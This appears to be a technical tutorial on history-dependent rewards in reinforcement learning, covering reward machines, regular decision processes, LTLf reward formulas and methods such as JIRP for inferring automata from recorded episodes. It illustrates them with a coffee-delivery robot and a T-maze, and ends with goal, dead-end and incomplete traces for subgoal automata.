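# Learning history-dependent rewards and regular decision processes from experience

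## Rewards and environments that depend on history

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Nearly all of the theory assumes that the next situation and the next reward depend only on the present situation and the action the agent takes in it. Many ordinary tasks break this assumption. For example, a robot that brings coffee should earn a reward only if somebody asked for the coffee, but the desk may look the same whether or not anybody did. The reward therefore depends on the history, which is the sequence of actions and observations up to the present step.

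An agent is unlikely to learn an arbitrary dependence on history, because long histories rarely repeat. But often only a little of the past matters, and a finite automaton can track it. Such an automaton has finitely many states, reads symbols one at a time and changes state by a fixed rule. An environment is a regular decision process (RDP) if its next observation and reward depend on the history only through the state of a finite automaton. If the automaton is known, the standard methods work almost unchanged. Inferring it from recorded experience is harder.

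### The Markov assumption

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The return is the discounted sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

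Neither p nor r has the past among its arguments. This is the Markov assumption, and the usual algorithms lean on it heavily. Write Q(s, a) for the best expected return still available once the agent takes action a in state s. Then

Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and the maximum over the next actions a′. The equation, which bears Richard Bellman's name, reduces planning over whole futures to filling in a table with one entry per state and action. For a robot on a floor of 25 cells with four possible moves, the table has 100 entries, however long the robot runs.

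### A reward that needs a memory

A coffee machine is in one corner of that floor, at (0, 0), and an office is at (3, 2), three cells east and two north. The robot fetches coffee by entering the corner cell. It earns 1 the first time it enters the office after fetching coffee, and nothing afterwards. Its state is the cell it stands in.

Suppose the robot starts at (2, 2), beside the office. It steps east into the office with nothing to deliver and earns 0. It walks the five steps to the coffee machine, comes back through (2, 2), steps east into the office again and earns 1. Then it repeats the trip and earns 0. The robot has made the same move between the same two cells three times, for rewards of 0, 1 and 0. No function r(s, a, s′) can return both values for one move, so the reward is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on the history as well as on the current state and action. A learner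 that records all three outcomes under "east from (2, 2)" learns an average that depends on how often the robot was carrying its first coffee.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) represents the missing memory as a reward machine, a finite automaton that reads event labels and outputs the reward at each step. The designer first picks the labels, which are symbols for things relevant to the reward. Two are enough for the coffee task, *coffee* and *office*. A labelling function then maps each move (s, a, s′) to the set of labels that hold for it. Entering (0, 0) gives *coffee*, entering (3, 2) gives *office*, and any other move gives the empty set. The reward machine for this task needs three states.

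- *No coffee* is the initial state. The label *coffee* moves the machine to *has coffee*, with reward 0. On any other input the machine stays where it is and outputs 0.
- In *has coffee*, the label *office* moves the machine to *delivered* and the output is 1. On any other input it stays, with output 0.
- In *delivered*, the machine stays for good and outputs 0 whatever happens.

The episode above takes 21 steps. Moves with an empty label change nothing, so the table leaves them out.

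| Step | Event label | Machine state before | Machine state after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | office | no coffee | no coffee | 0 |
| 6 | coffee | no coffee | has coffee | 0 |
| 11 | office | has coffee | delivered | 1 |
| 16 | coffee | delivered | delivered | 0 |
| 21 | office | delivered | delivered | 0 |

A trace of an episode is the recorded sequence of labels with their rewards. Where no one has defined labels, a trace holds the actions, observations and rewards themselves. The machine keeps only which of three situations the robot is in, and discards the robot's route and the number of visits to the office.

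The literature uses two kinds of automata with outputs. The output of a Mealy machine depends on the state and the symbol just read, while the output of a Moore machine depends only on the state. The coffee machine above is a Mealy machine, since the 1 belongs to a transition. A Moore machine that outputs plain numbers would need a fourth state for the same task, which the robot would occupy for one step between *has coffee* and *delivered*, to output the 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues call the version with numbers on transitions a "simple" reward machine. Their general version attaches a reward function over moves to each machine state, and they show that the simple kind is a special case of it.

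### Putting the memory into the state

Adding the machine's state to the robot's position turns the task into an ordinary MDP, called the product of the environment and the automaton. Each state of the product is a pair (s, u) of the robot's cell s and the machine's state u. When the robot moves from s to s′, the first component changes with the original probability p(s′ | s, a), and the second changes to the state the machine reaches from u on the label of that move. The reward is the machine's output, which is now a function of the pair and the move. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that any policy on the pairs earns the same expected return in the product as in the original task, so solving the product also solves the original task.

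With 25 cells and 3 machine states, the product has 25 × 3 = 75 states, so the table of Q-values grows from 100 entries to 300. Two of the 75 states never occur in an episode that starts at (2, 2). The robot cannot be on the coffee cell in *no coffee* or in the office in *has coffee*, because entering those cells changes the machine's state.

The cell (1, 1), two steps from the coffee and three from the office, illustrates the gain. Let γ be 0.9 and suppose every move succeeds. In *has coffee*, the best return is 0.9² = 0.81, and the robot should head for the office. In *no coffee*, it has seven steps to go, two to the coffee and five from there to the office, so the best return is 0.9⁶, about 0.53, and the robot should head the other way, toward the coffee. In *delivered*, the return is 0. A table indexed by cells alone has one row for all three cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

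However, the product can have many states. Ten independent errands of this kind, each with its own three-state machine, would give 25 × 3¹⁰ product states, or about 1.5 million.

This construction is older than the term "reward machine". In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) observed that designers could always make a reward Markovian by adding variables to the state, but that finding a small set of such variables took considerable ingenuity. They proposed attaching rewards to formulas in a temporal logic of the past, with operators such as "previously" and "once", and having an algorithm expand the state space. For the coffee task, let D stand for "the robot is in the office and has at some point fetched coffee". Their formula for rewarding a goal only the first time it is achieved gives the robot a reward of 1 when D is true now and was false at every earlier step.

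Their algorithm labels each state with just enough history to determine present and future rewards. One of their small examples gives a reward when Q holds now and P held two steps ago. The algorithm expands the four base states defined by P and Q into 12. A state where Q is false has to record only whether P held one step ago, while a state where Q is true has to record whether P held at each of the last two steps, because the reward can occur there. Some formulas require many labels under any method. To give a reward whenever P held exactly n steps ago, the state must record P's value at each of the last n steps, which takes 2ⁿ labels. Recording whether P ever held in the past takes only one bit, however long ago it held. How far back the relevant event lies is therefore a poor guide to how much memory a task needs.

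### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

For some tasks, no reward defined on the original states can remove the need for memory. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories. For each kind, they gave an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express. In their simplest example, an agent on a grid must keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Another example has two states and two actions, and accepts only the two policies that use each action in exactly one state. Any reward that makes both policies optimal makes both actions optimal in both states, so the two policies that repeat one action are also optimal. When they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, some were inexpressible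 under nearly every setting they tried, so the problem is not limited to hand-picked examples. They also gave polynomial-time algorithms that construct a suitable Markov reward or report that none exists. The results cover finite environments with deterministic policies and rewards, and compare policies by their value from the start state. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) goes beyond counterexamples and derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to express particular kinds of policy ordering.

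Memory helps with the grid example because a reward machine could store the first direction and output 1 only for moves that repeat it. It does not help with everything on the list, since no reward of any kind can separate two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Abel and colleagues had set history-based rewards aside partly because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, which made such rewards doubtful as a target for learning. A finite automaton addresses part of this concern by grouping histories of any length into a fixed number of states.

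### When the observations have a memory too

In the coffee task, only the reward depended on history, and the robot's movements followed ordinary transition probabilities. *Regular Decision Processes* (Brafman and De Giacomo, 2019) lets the transitions depend on history too. In one of its examples, a car drives from A to B, and today's weather alone does not determine the risk of damage. If it has rained, and the temperature then fell below zero and has stayed very low since, the car arrives damaged with probability 0.1 and, with a further probability of 0.1, is damaged and does not arrive. If it has rained and merely not warmed up since, each of these probabilities is 0.01.

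A regular decision process is defined by two lists. The first contains rules, each with a condition on the history, an action, and a probability distribution over the variables that the action changes. For any action, at most one condition can hold at a time. The second list pairs conditions with rewards. The conditions are formulas of linear dynamic logic over finite traces, a temporal logic with exactly the expressive power of regular expressions, which is why the process is called "regular". A finite automaton can therefore check each condition, but it needs a state for each count, so it can count up to any fixed number but not without bound. For example, the model cannot express a reward for having served exactly as many cups of coffee as people have requested if the number of requests is unbounded.

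Later work mostly skips the logic. Ronca and De Giacomo (2021), in *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes*, define the process directly by automata with outputs, and Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes*, use a Moore machine that reads pairs of an action and the observation that followed it. Its output at each state is a pair of functions instead of a number. For automaton state q and action a, they give the probability θₒ(o | q, a) of the next observation o and the probability θᵣ(r | q, a) of the next reward r. If q(h) is the state to which history h leads, then

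P(o, r | h, a) = θₒ(o | q(h), a) · θᵣ(r | q(h), a).

All histories h that lead to the same automaton state q(h) are equivalent for predicting what comes next, so the process is Markov in its automaton states, though not in its observations. The agent never observes q(h), but if it knows the automaton, it can compute q(h) from what it has seen and done. It can then act optimally using q(h) alone, because at least one optimal policy depends only on the automaton state.

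The standard small example is the T-maze, which Bakker used in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* to test whether a neural network could learn to bridge long delays. An agent starts at one end of a corridor of length N that ends in a T-junction. At the start it observes either 011 or 110, which indicates which arm of the T holds the goal. It then observes 101 in every corridor cell and 010 at the junction. Turning towards the goal gives a reward of 4, turning away gives −0.1, and either turn ends the episode. Bakker varied N from 5 to 70.

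The correct turn at the junction depends on a sign that the agent saw at least N steps earlier. The next observation also depends on history. Because the corridor cells all look the same, whether the agent next sees another 101 or the junction's 010 depends on how far it has already walked. Deb and colleagues write out the automaton for N = 10 as an initial state followed by two parallel copies of the maze's 13 cells, one for each sign. The first observation selects the copy, so remembering the sign takes one bit, and the rest of the memory tracks the agent's position as it moves. The two copies differ in which arm gives the reward. Their version also has a step counter, because their episodes have a fixed length, and it gives a reward of 1 at the goal.

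### Between full and partial observation

The RDP has neighbours on both sides, and they differ in what they assume about anything the agent cannot see.

| Model | The next observation and reward depend on | Assumption about hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | the present observation and the action | there is none; the observation is the state |
| k-order MDP | the last k observations and the action | nothing relevant is older than k steps |
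| RDP | the automaton state and the action | the history determines it exactly, through a finite automaton |
| Partially observable MDP | an unobserved state and the action | it exists, and the agent may never know it for certain |

A k-order MDP, which remembers only the last k steps, fails in the T-maze for any fixed k, because an agent that lingers in the corridor for k steps pushes the sign out of the window. A window as long as the whole episode would work, but it would have too many possible contents to be practical. Four actions and four observations make 16 pairs, so a ten-step window has 16¹⁰ possible contents, roughly 10¹², most of which never occur. By comparison, the automaton has 27 states without its step counter.

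A partially observable MDP (POMDP) has a state that the agent does not see and observations that depend on it, possibly with noise. The agent's best summary of the past is a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states, and there can be infinitely many beliefs. Brafman and De Giacomo show that RDPs correspond exactly to the POMDPs whose hidden variables are regular functions of the observed ones. *Regular decision processes* (Brafman and De Giacomo, 2024), the extended version in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, describes an RDP as a POMDP whose hidden state is a regular function of the entire history.

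The restriction still allows for chance. If the sign in the T-maze were wrong one time in ten, the agent would never be sure of the goal before it turned, but the automaton would need no new states, because after either sign the indicated arm would give the reward with probability 0.9. If every step in the corridor gave another unreliable hint, the agent's belief would depend on how many more hints had favored one arm than the other. If the agent could stay in the corridor indefinitely, that difference would have no bound, and no finite automaton could track it exactly.

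Brafman and De Giacomo prove that for every partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) with discounted rewards, and any tolerance ε > 0, some regular decision process (RDP) has an optimal policy that comes within ε of the best possible return in the POMDP. The RDP constructed in the proof can be very large, because its automaton stores complete histories up to a horizon beyond which discounting makes rewards negligible. With γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1, the horizon is 44 steps, and 16 action-observation pairs allow about 10⁵³ histories of that length. They name bounding the size of such approximations as an open problem. They also point out that finding an optimal policy is undecidable for infinite-horizon POMDPs but decidable for RDPs. In the worst case, however, the time for an RDP grows doubly exponentially with the size of its formulas, although the automata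 are often compact in practice.

The stronger attraction of an RDP is that it refers only to actions, observations and rewards, all of which appear in the agent's own records. Writing down a POMDP requires specifying the hidden states, which is awkward when the environment is unfamiliar. Brafman and De Giacomo therefore ended their 2019 paper with an outline, then purely theoretical, of how an agent could learn the automaton from observed traces.

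## Choosing between writing the reward and learning it

An agent does not need to learn an automaton that a person can write down. The designer of the coffee task knew that fetching comes before delivering and that only the first delivery counts, and the resulting reward machine had three states. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that in most applications of reinforcement learning, a person has to program the reward function anyway. The code then already contains the structure of the task, but an agent that sees only the rewards cannot use it. Learning the automaton becomes attractive when no such code exists or when nobody can inspect the source of the rewards.

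### What the designer writes

A written reward machine consists of event labels and their labelling function, states and transitions that set the order of the subtasks, and rewards on the transitions.

A designer can get any one of these wrong while the other two are right. If the labelling function reports *coffee* whenever the robot touches the coffee machine, the robot can earn the reward of 1 with an empty tray. If the designer forgot that the robot can spill the coffee, the reward machine lacks a transition from *has coffee* back to *no coffee*. And if the designer adds a small bonus for every visit to the coffee machine, the robot may collect the most reward by stepping in and out of that cell forever.

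In return, the written machine makes the policy quicker to learn. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward machines and QRM, a learning method that keeps one table of Q-values for each machine state. Suppose the robot steps from (2, 2) into the office in the state *no coffee* and earns 0. The machine also gives the reward for the same move in the other two states, 1 in *has coffee* and 0 in *delivered*, so QRM updates all three tables from one move. A learner that sees only the reward gets one update. With finite tables, QRM converges to an optimal policy.

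Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, have the designer attach rewards to formulas instead. LTLf is a temporal logic for finite sequences. Its operator X means "at the next step", and U means "until". The agent earns the reward at each step where the history so far satisfies the formula. With c for *coffee*, o for *office*, and *last* for a proposition that holds only at the final step of the history, the coffee task becomes

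¬c U ( c ∧ X( ¬o U ( o ∧ last ) ) ).

The formula is true of a history that ends with the robot's first visit to the office after it first fetches coffee. In the 21-step episode from the coffee example, only the history that ends at step 11 satisfies it. The history that ends at step 1 contains no coffee, and the one that ends at step 21 contains an earlier delivery.

An algorithm then turns the formula into an automaton. The smallest automaton for this formula has the same four states that a Moore machine needs for the task: before the coffee, carrying it, the moment of delivery, and everything afterwards. Brafman and colleagues guarantee that their construction is minimal and compositional. Their examples include serving coffee only after a request and always closing a door after opening it. Such rules apply throughout an episode and are often easier to state as a formula than as a diagram.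 LTLf cannot express a reward for every second cup, because it cannot track whether a count is odd or even, but LDLf and reward machines can express it.

Such formulas can also constrain an agent that already has its own reward. A restraining bolt, named after a device that controls droids in the *Star Wars* films, is a separate module with its own sensors and its own rewarded formulas. For example, the coffee robot could keep its delivery reward while a bolt that can see the doors adds a reward whenever the robot closes one it has opened. The combined reward depends on the history, but the robot can learn to earn it if it receives the state of the bolt's automaton along with its own observations. *Reinforcement Learning for LTLf/LDLf Goals* (De Giacomo, 2018) reports experiments in which the agent's features and the goal's features stayed separate in this way. The bolt works only through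 rewards, so the robot will leave doors open if closing them reduces its delivery reward by more than the bolt adds.

### What learning can and cannot replace

A learner needs a source that already gives the reward, such as a customer who tips the robot, a supervisor who presses a button to reward it, or an old simulator whose scoring code nobody has. The learner then looks for what it must remember about the past to explain the recorded rewards.

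The three-state machine explains the rewards in the 21-step episode, where the robot received 0, then 1, then 0 at the office. So does a two-state machine in which every visit to the coffee machine switches the state and the office gives a reward of 1 in only one state. The two machines agree on all 21 steps but differ on other episodes. If the robot delivers a coffee, leaves the office and walks straight back in, the two-state machine wrongly predicts a second reward. If the robot visits the coffee machine twice before its first delivery, the two-state machine wrongly predicts no reward for that delivery. A learner that prefers small machines will choose the wrong one until its data are varied enough to include an episode on which the machines differ.

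No amount of data corrects an error in the rewards. Suppose the designer of the coffee reward forgot the words "the first time", so that once the robot has fetched one coffee, every entry into the office gives a reward of 1. A learner with enough data will recover this rule exactly, as a machine with two states and a reward on a loop. An agent that plans with the machine will fetch one coffee and then repeatedly step in and out of the office. With γ = 0.9 and the robot beside the office with its coffee, the discounted return is 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.3, compared with 1 under the intended rule. Every further trace would confirm the faulty machine, because the traces don't record what the designer intended.

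Learning can therefore replace knowledge of how a task is structured, but not the judgement of what deserves a reward. Whoever set up the rewards made that judgement, well or badly. Learning how observations depend on the history in a regular decision process requires no such judgement, because a model that reproduces the environment's behaviour exactly is correct.

| | Writing the reward | Learning it |
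|---|---|---|
| Source of information | A person's knowledge of the task | Recorded traces with their payments |
| Prior knowledge needed | Labels, structure and payments | Usually the labels, and often a limit on the number of states |
| Typical error | A forgotten case, or a payment that invites a detour | Too little memory, or an exact copy of a faulty reward |
| How the error shows | The agent earns its reward without doing what the designer wanted | Too little memory shows as wrong predictions on new traces; a copied fault shows only in behaviour, or to a reader who knows the intention |
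| What can be proved | Properties of the machine, such as the absence of paying loops | Agreement with the recorded payments and, under further assumptions, a policy close to optimal for them |
| Cost in data | None for the machine; the policy and any learned labels still need data | Enough varied traces to separate the automaton states, in addition to the data for the policy |

### Machines that language models draft

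Several recent systems do not fit neatly into either category. They are easiest to classify by where the labels, the structure and the reward values each come from.

In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) gave the language model GPT-4o an English description of the task and a picture of the environment. GPT-4o then wrote the reward machine, Python code for the labelling function, and an instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". One copy of the model drafts the machine and another criticises the draft, over several rounds. A person can replace the second copy. The policy receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction, so learning to pick up blue keys can help it pick up red ones.

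On three hard tasks in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys and doors, the agent with the drafted machine came close to the maximum reward, while none of the baselines made progress. In a Minecraft-like world, it learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, while the same algorithm without the machine barely advanced. Each result is an average over three training runs. However, the baselines had to find a reward given only at the end of the task, so these experiments mostly measure how much intermediate rewards help. To estimate how often drafts are correct, Creus Castanver and colleagues had other language models write machines for 1,000 tasks and a further model grade them. Larger models received better grades, but the grading model could itself be wrong.

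Their record of human corrections is more informative. People intervened in three of the seven environments or groups of environments. In one MiniGrid task, the first draft of the structure lacked a transition for when the agent drops the key after picking it up. In another, the draft gave rewards too rarely, and a person advised the model to reward progress such as entering a new room. In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the rewards led the arm to grasp an object without taking it anywhere. A person rescaled the reward values without changing the events.

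In this system the drafted rewards are added to the environment's own reward for reaching the goal. Creus Castanver and colleagues argue that the added rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged if no loop in the machine has a positive total and the final reward exceeds everything the agent could collect before it. In the corrected key task, for example, picking up the key earns 0.1 and losing it brings a penalty of 0.1. Their proof is only a sketch, and the two amounts no longer cancel under discounting. An agent that picks up the key and drops it one step later gains a net 0.1 × (1 − γ), which is 0.01 for γ = 0.9. This is negligible beside a goal reward of 1, but the first condition requires a total of zero or less.

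The labelling code in this approach relies on the environment's source code, which a robot with a camera does not have. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) therefore uses a model that can interpret images, Gemma-4-31B, to decide which labels hold. The same model drafts the labels and the machines. Over 12 tasks with ten drafts each, 114 of the 120 machines were equivalent to the one an expert had written, and all 120 were when the expert supplied the labels. The six failures were malformed, for example because two transitions applied at once, and a program can detect such errors without knowing the task. But in three robot tasks whose subtasks could be done in several orders, the model never produced a correct machine when asked for the whole machine at once, even with the expert's labels. It succeeded in all 30 runs when it wrote one machine per subtask and an algorithm combined them.

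The policies, however, were trained with the expert's machines, so no single experiment tested the whole process from a sentence to learned behaviour. These runs tested the image labels. In a grid world, the labels were 99.6% accurate and success rates were between 0.95 and 1.00. In a simulated scene with a robot arm, the model was right about whether a window was open in only 59% of the frames. The learner closed a drawer and the window and then locked both in 53% of episodes, compared with 97% when it had the true labels. A different learning algorithm reached 92% with the same image labels, so how much wrong labels reduce success also depends on the learner. Parac and Ardon also used some correctly labelled trajectories to estimate how often each label was wrong.

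*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* by Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) reverses this division of labour. A person writes the reward machine's structure and rewards, and the agent learns only the labels, from recordings in which every state is correctly labelled. The recordings were 5,000 random walks of 100 steps in a grid world and 350 trajectories of a simulated robot arm that the researchers steered by hand. The agent then applies its learned labels to new experience and uses the machine to compute its own rewards.

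For comparison, Li and colleagues trained a neural network on the same recordings to predict the rewards of every task directly, without a machine. In the grid world, it predicted almost no reward for most tasks, probably because random walks rarely complete them. With the robot arm, the resulting policy earned a high return by the network's estimate but close to nothing by the true labels. The agent with the written machine learned to lift and hold a red box, earning an average return of 1,538, while the best recording had earned 736. The experiment shows how much a written structure can add when successful examples are scarce, but it doesn't test automaton learning, because the network did not try to infer an automaton.

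| System | Labels | Structure | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toro Icarte and colleagues | a person | a person | a person |
| Creus Castanver and colleagues | a language model, as code | a language model, with some human corrections | the environment for the goal; a language model for the steps towards it |
| Parac and Ardon | a model that looks at images | a language model in the drafting tests; experts in the policy training | as for the structure |
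| Li and colleagues | learned from labelled recordings | a person | a person |
| Advice-guided learning | a person | partly a person, partly the recorded traces | the environment |
| Learning from traces alone | usually a person | the recorded traces | the environment |

The first four rows count as writing the reward, even where a model does the writing, because their structure comes from a description of the task and uses no recorded rewards. A machine drafted by a model can therefore misstate the task in the same ways as one written by a designer, and the description is the reference for checking it.

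Advice-guided learning is closer to learning the reward than to writing it. A person states what they know about the task, which may be incomplete, and the learner looks for a machine that fits both the advice and the recorded rewards. For the coffee robot, the advice might be that no two rewards occur without a new coffee between them. This rules out the two-state machine that fitted the 21-step episode, without the need for another episode. Creus Castanver and colleagues describe a variant by Alsadat and others in which a language model gives the advice and a logic solver constructs the machine.

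Advice can also conflict with the observed rewards. If the agent is rewarded every time it enters the office, the traces contradict the advice that it needs a new coffee each time. A learner that treats the observed rewards as correct will discard the advice, which is sensible if the adviser was mistaken. But the conflict could just as well mean that the reward is faulty, so a person should know about it before the learner discards any advice.

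### Whether a reader would notice the fault

A copied fault might do little harm if people can read the learned automaton and notice what is wrong. Li and colleagues claim that auditors could read, simulate and formally verify a reward machine before anyone uses it, but they did not test this with auditors.

The reply works for the faulty coffee reward. The learned machine has two states, and anyone who knows that only one delivery should count will see the reward on the loop. A program could list all loops with a positive total reward, but it could not decide which are faults, because some tasks are supposed to have such loops. For example, in one of the grid-world tasks, the agent earns a reward every time it completes a tour of three triangles.

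Larger machines are harder to check. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o to draft a machine for visiting six objects in a prescribed order of colours. Their own solution had 10 states and 18 transitions. Each of GPT-4o's five drafts had one wrong transition. A newer model, o3, was right in all five attempts at this task and at each of three simpler ones. The researchers could find the wrong transitions because they had an exact description of the intended reward. Someone reading a learned machine often has no such description, and the machine's states are numbered instead of named.

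The diagram also does not show whether the labels are right. In the drawer-and-window task, the machine was correct but the labels were wrong, so reading the diagram would not have explained the failures. The coffee robot with the empty tray is a similar case. People find such faults by comparing labels with images or watching what the agent does.

Watching the agent is less reliable early in training. *RHYVE* by Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared candidate rewards by briefly continuing to train a copy of the same half-trained policy under each one. The rankings were unreliable while the policy was still weak and became informative only later in training. A reward can therefore look harmless in early tests because the agent is not yet good enough to exploit it.

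Readability is still useful, since a fault in the structure or rewards of a small machine is much easier to see than one in a neural network. But to recognize a fault, the reader has to know the reward's purpose, and a designer who knows that could often have written the machine instead of learning it.

### When each is the better choice

Writing the reward is better if somebody can state the order of the subtasks and the labels are easy to detect. It is also the only choice for rules about events that the data do not contain. If no recorded robot ever entered a forbidden room, a learner cannot infer the penalty for entering it. However, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) argue in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* that specifying a reward machine by hand is laborious and prone to error in complex environments. Language models reduce the labour, and the results for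 GPT-4o and o3 suggest that they also make fewer errors as they improve, but somebody still has to check the machines they draft.

Learning is preferable if a trustworthy source already provides the reward but nobody can state its rule, and if the agent can gather traces varied enough to reveal that rule. The customer who tips is a good example, because the robot's owner wants the tips whatever the reason behind them. Learning is also the natural choice if the observations depend on history, since the agent can measure dynamics that a designer could only guess. If nothing provides a reward but somebody can demonstrate the task, methods such as that of Shehab and colleagues infer the reward machine from the demonstrated behaviour.

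A designer can write some parts of the reward and learn others. If the order of the subtasks is obvious but the robot has only a camera, it makes sense to write the reward machine and learn the labels. If observed rewards are available but look suspect, the designer can write a few rules that the reward should obey and test the learned machine against them.

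## Inferring a reward machine from recorded episodes

A learner that doesn't know the rule behind a reward has to infer it from traces of event labels and rewards. The basic problem is to find the smallest reward machine that reproduces every recorded reward.

If the machine didn't have to be the smallest, the problem would be trivial. A machine with a separate state for every recorded beginning of an episode reproduces all the rewards, but it predicts nothing about an episode that departs from the recorded ones. To generalize, the learner has to send different histories to the same state, and a limit on the number of states forces it to do so. But the preference for few states is only a guess about the task, and it led to the wrong machine for the 21-step episode.

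The search is also hard. Gold (1978), in *Complexity of Automaton Identification from Given Data*, proved that deciding whether an automaton with at most n states fits a given set of data is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. With two labels and two possible rewards, there are 256 ways to fill in a two-state machine, 46,656 for three states and about 10²⁶ for ten. Practical methods either rely on their instances being easier than the worst case or give up the guarantee of finding the smallest machine.

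### The coffee task from five traces

Suppose the coffee robot has recorded four episodes. The table again leaves out moves with an empty label.

| Trace | Event labels | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | office | 0 |
| 2 | coffee, office | 0, 1 |
| 3 | office, coffee, office | 0, 0, 1 |
| 4 | coffee, office, office | 0, 1, 0 |

One state is not enough, because *office* earns 0 in trace 1 and 1 in trace 2. With two states, *coffee* must move the machine from its initial state to one where *office* earns 1, to fit traces 1 and 2. *Office* must then move it back, because the second visit in trace 4 earns nothing. The simplest such machine rewards every delivery of a fresh coffee. It fits all four traces but is wrong, because only the first delivery should count.

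In a fifth episode, the robot fetches coffee, delivers it, fetches another and delivers that too, for rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 0. Any two-state machine that fits the first four traces is back in its initial state after the first delivery, so it wrongly predicts a reward of 1 for the second. The learner therefore needs a third state, in which the robot has already delivered.

Even now, the traces do not determine the machine. No trace continues after a second visit to the office in trace 4, for example, so the machine could go anywhere at that point. Counting all such gaps, 24 different sets of transitions among three states fit the five traces. Four more short traces would leave only the intended one:

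- *office, office*, with no reward;
- *coffee, coffee, office*, with a reward at the end;
- *coffee, office, coffee, coffee, office*, with a reward only for the first delivery;
- *coffee, office, office, coffee, office*, again with a reward only for the first delivery.

A learner that stops as soon as it has the right number of states may therefore still have the wrong machine.

### Acting, finding a contradiction and solving again

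The robot can also collect traces while it learns. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2020) introduced JIRP, which alternates between learning a policy and revising the machine. The agent acts on the product of the environment and its current machine, and learns Q-values as if the machine were correct. When an episode brings a reward that differs from the machine's output, the agent adds the trace to its sample and computes a new machine, the smallest that fits the sample.

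A SAT solver searches for a reward machine with a fixed number of states. It takes a logical formula over true-or-false variables and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. The variables represent whether a label leads from one machine state to another, whether a label earns a certain reward in a certain state, and whether the machine is in a certain state after a certain recorded prefix. The constraints require each pair of state and label to have exactly one successor, each trace to have a run through the machine, and each step to earn its recorded reward.

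The five coffee traces have nine distinct prefixes, counting the empty one. With two states, there are 8 transition variables, 8 reward variables and 18 variables for the runs, and the solver proves that no assignment works. With three states, there are 57 variables in total, and the solver finds a machine. Because the search tries one state, then two, then three, the first machine it finds has the fewest states possible.

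Xu and colleagues prove that the method converges to an optimal policy with probability 1. The true machine fits every trace, so the smallest machine that fits the recorded traces never has more states than the true one, and only finitely many machines are that small. Each contradiction permanently rules out the current machine. If the agent never stops exploring, it eventually meets any contradiction that can occur within an episode, so it cannot keep a wrong machine forever.

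The condition on episode length is easy to overlook. From (2, 2), the robot needs 4 moves to fetch its first coffee and three further trips of 5 moves each to complete a second delivery. If episodes end after 18 moves, the robot never sees that the second delivery earns no reward, and a machine that rewards every delivery predicts every reward correctly. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the length needed. If two reward machines disagree on some possible episode, they disagree on one whose length is at most the number of environment states multiplied by the sizes of both machines. For the coffee task, this is 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 moves, although 19 are enough. The original bound for JIRP can grow exponentially with the number of environment states.

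When a new machine replaces the old one, the old Q-values also belong to states that no longer exist. Xu and colleagues copy them from old states to equivalent new ones, meaning states that output the same rewards for every possible future sequence of labels. This is safe because equivalent states have the same optimal Q-values. But it doesn't help in the coffee task. Every state of the two-state machine outputs a reward for some later delivery that the three-state machine does not, so no old state is equivalent to a new one, and the robot would have to learn the way to the coffee machine again.

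Corazza and colleagues use a looser rule in their own method, running the recorded prefixes through both machines and starting each new state with the Q-values of the old state that shares the most prefixes with it. On the five coffee traces, this gives the new *no coffee* and *has coffee* the values of their old counterparts. *Delivered* shares four of its five prefixes with the old *no coffee*, so after a delivery the robot will at first go for another coffee, until it learns that this earns nothing. In their experiments, this transfer raised the average return over the first 100,000 steps by 15.5 points in one task and 4.5 in another, compared with starting afresh. The final returns were within a point of each other. Copying by equivalence, with a fallback for states that had no equivalent, was about as fast.

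Xu and colleagues tested JIRP on an autonomous vehicle scenario, an office world and a Minecraft-like world. In many of the tasks, JIRP converged quickly, while ordinary Q-learning and hierarchical reinforcement learning did not converge to an optimal policy after a substantial number of training steps. These baselines had no automaton, so the comparison shows the value of memory more than the value of JIRP's method for inferring the automaton. Later work relaxed the assumptions. Members of the same group let the learner make its own queries, and *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) allowed for sensors that get the labels wrong.

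### Goals, dead ends and unfinished episodes

For some tasks, it is enough to know how each episode ended. In *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues (2021) sort traces into three kinds. Goal traces complete the task, dead-end traces leave the agent unable to complete it, and incomplete traces do neither. The automaton must reach an accepting state on every goal trace, a rejecting state on every dead-end trace, and neither on an incomplete trace.

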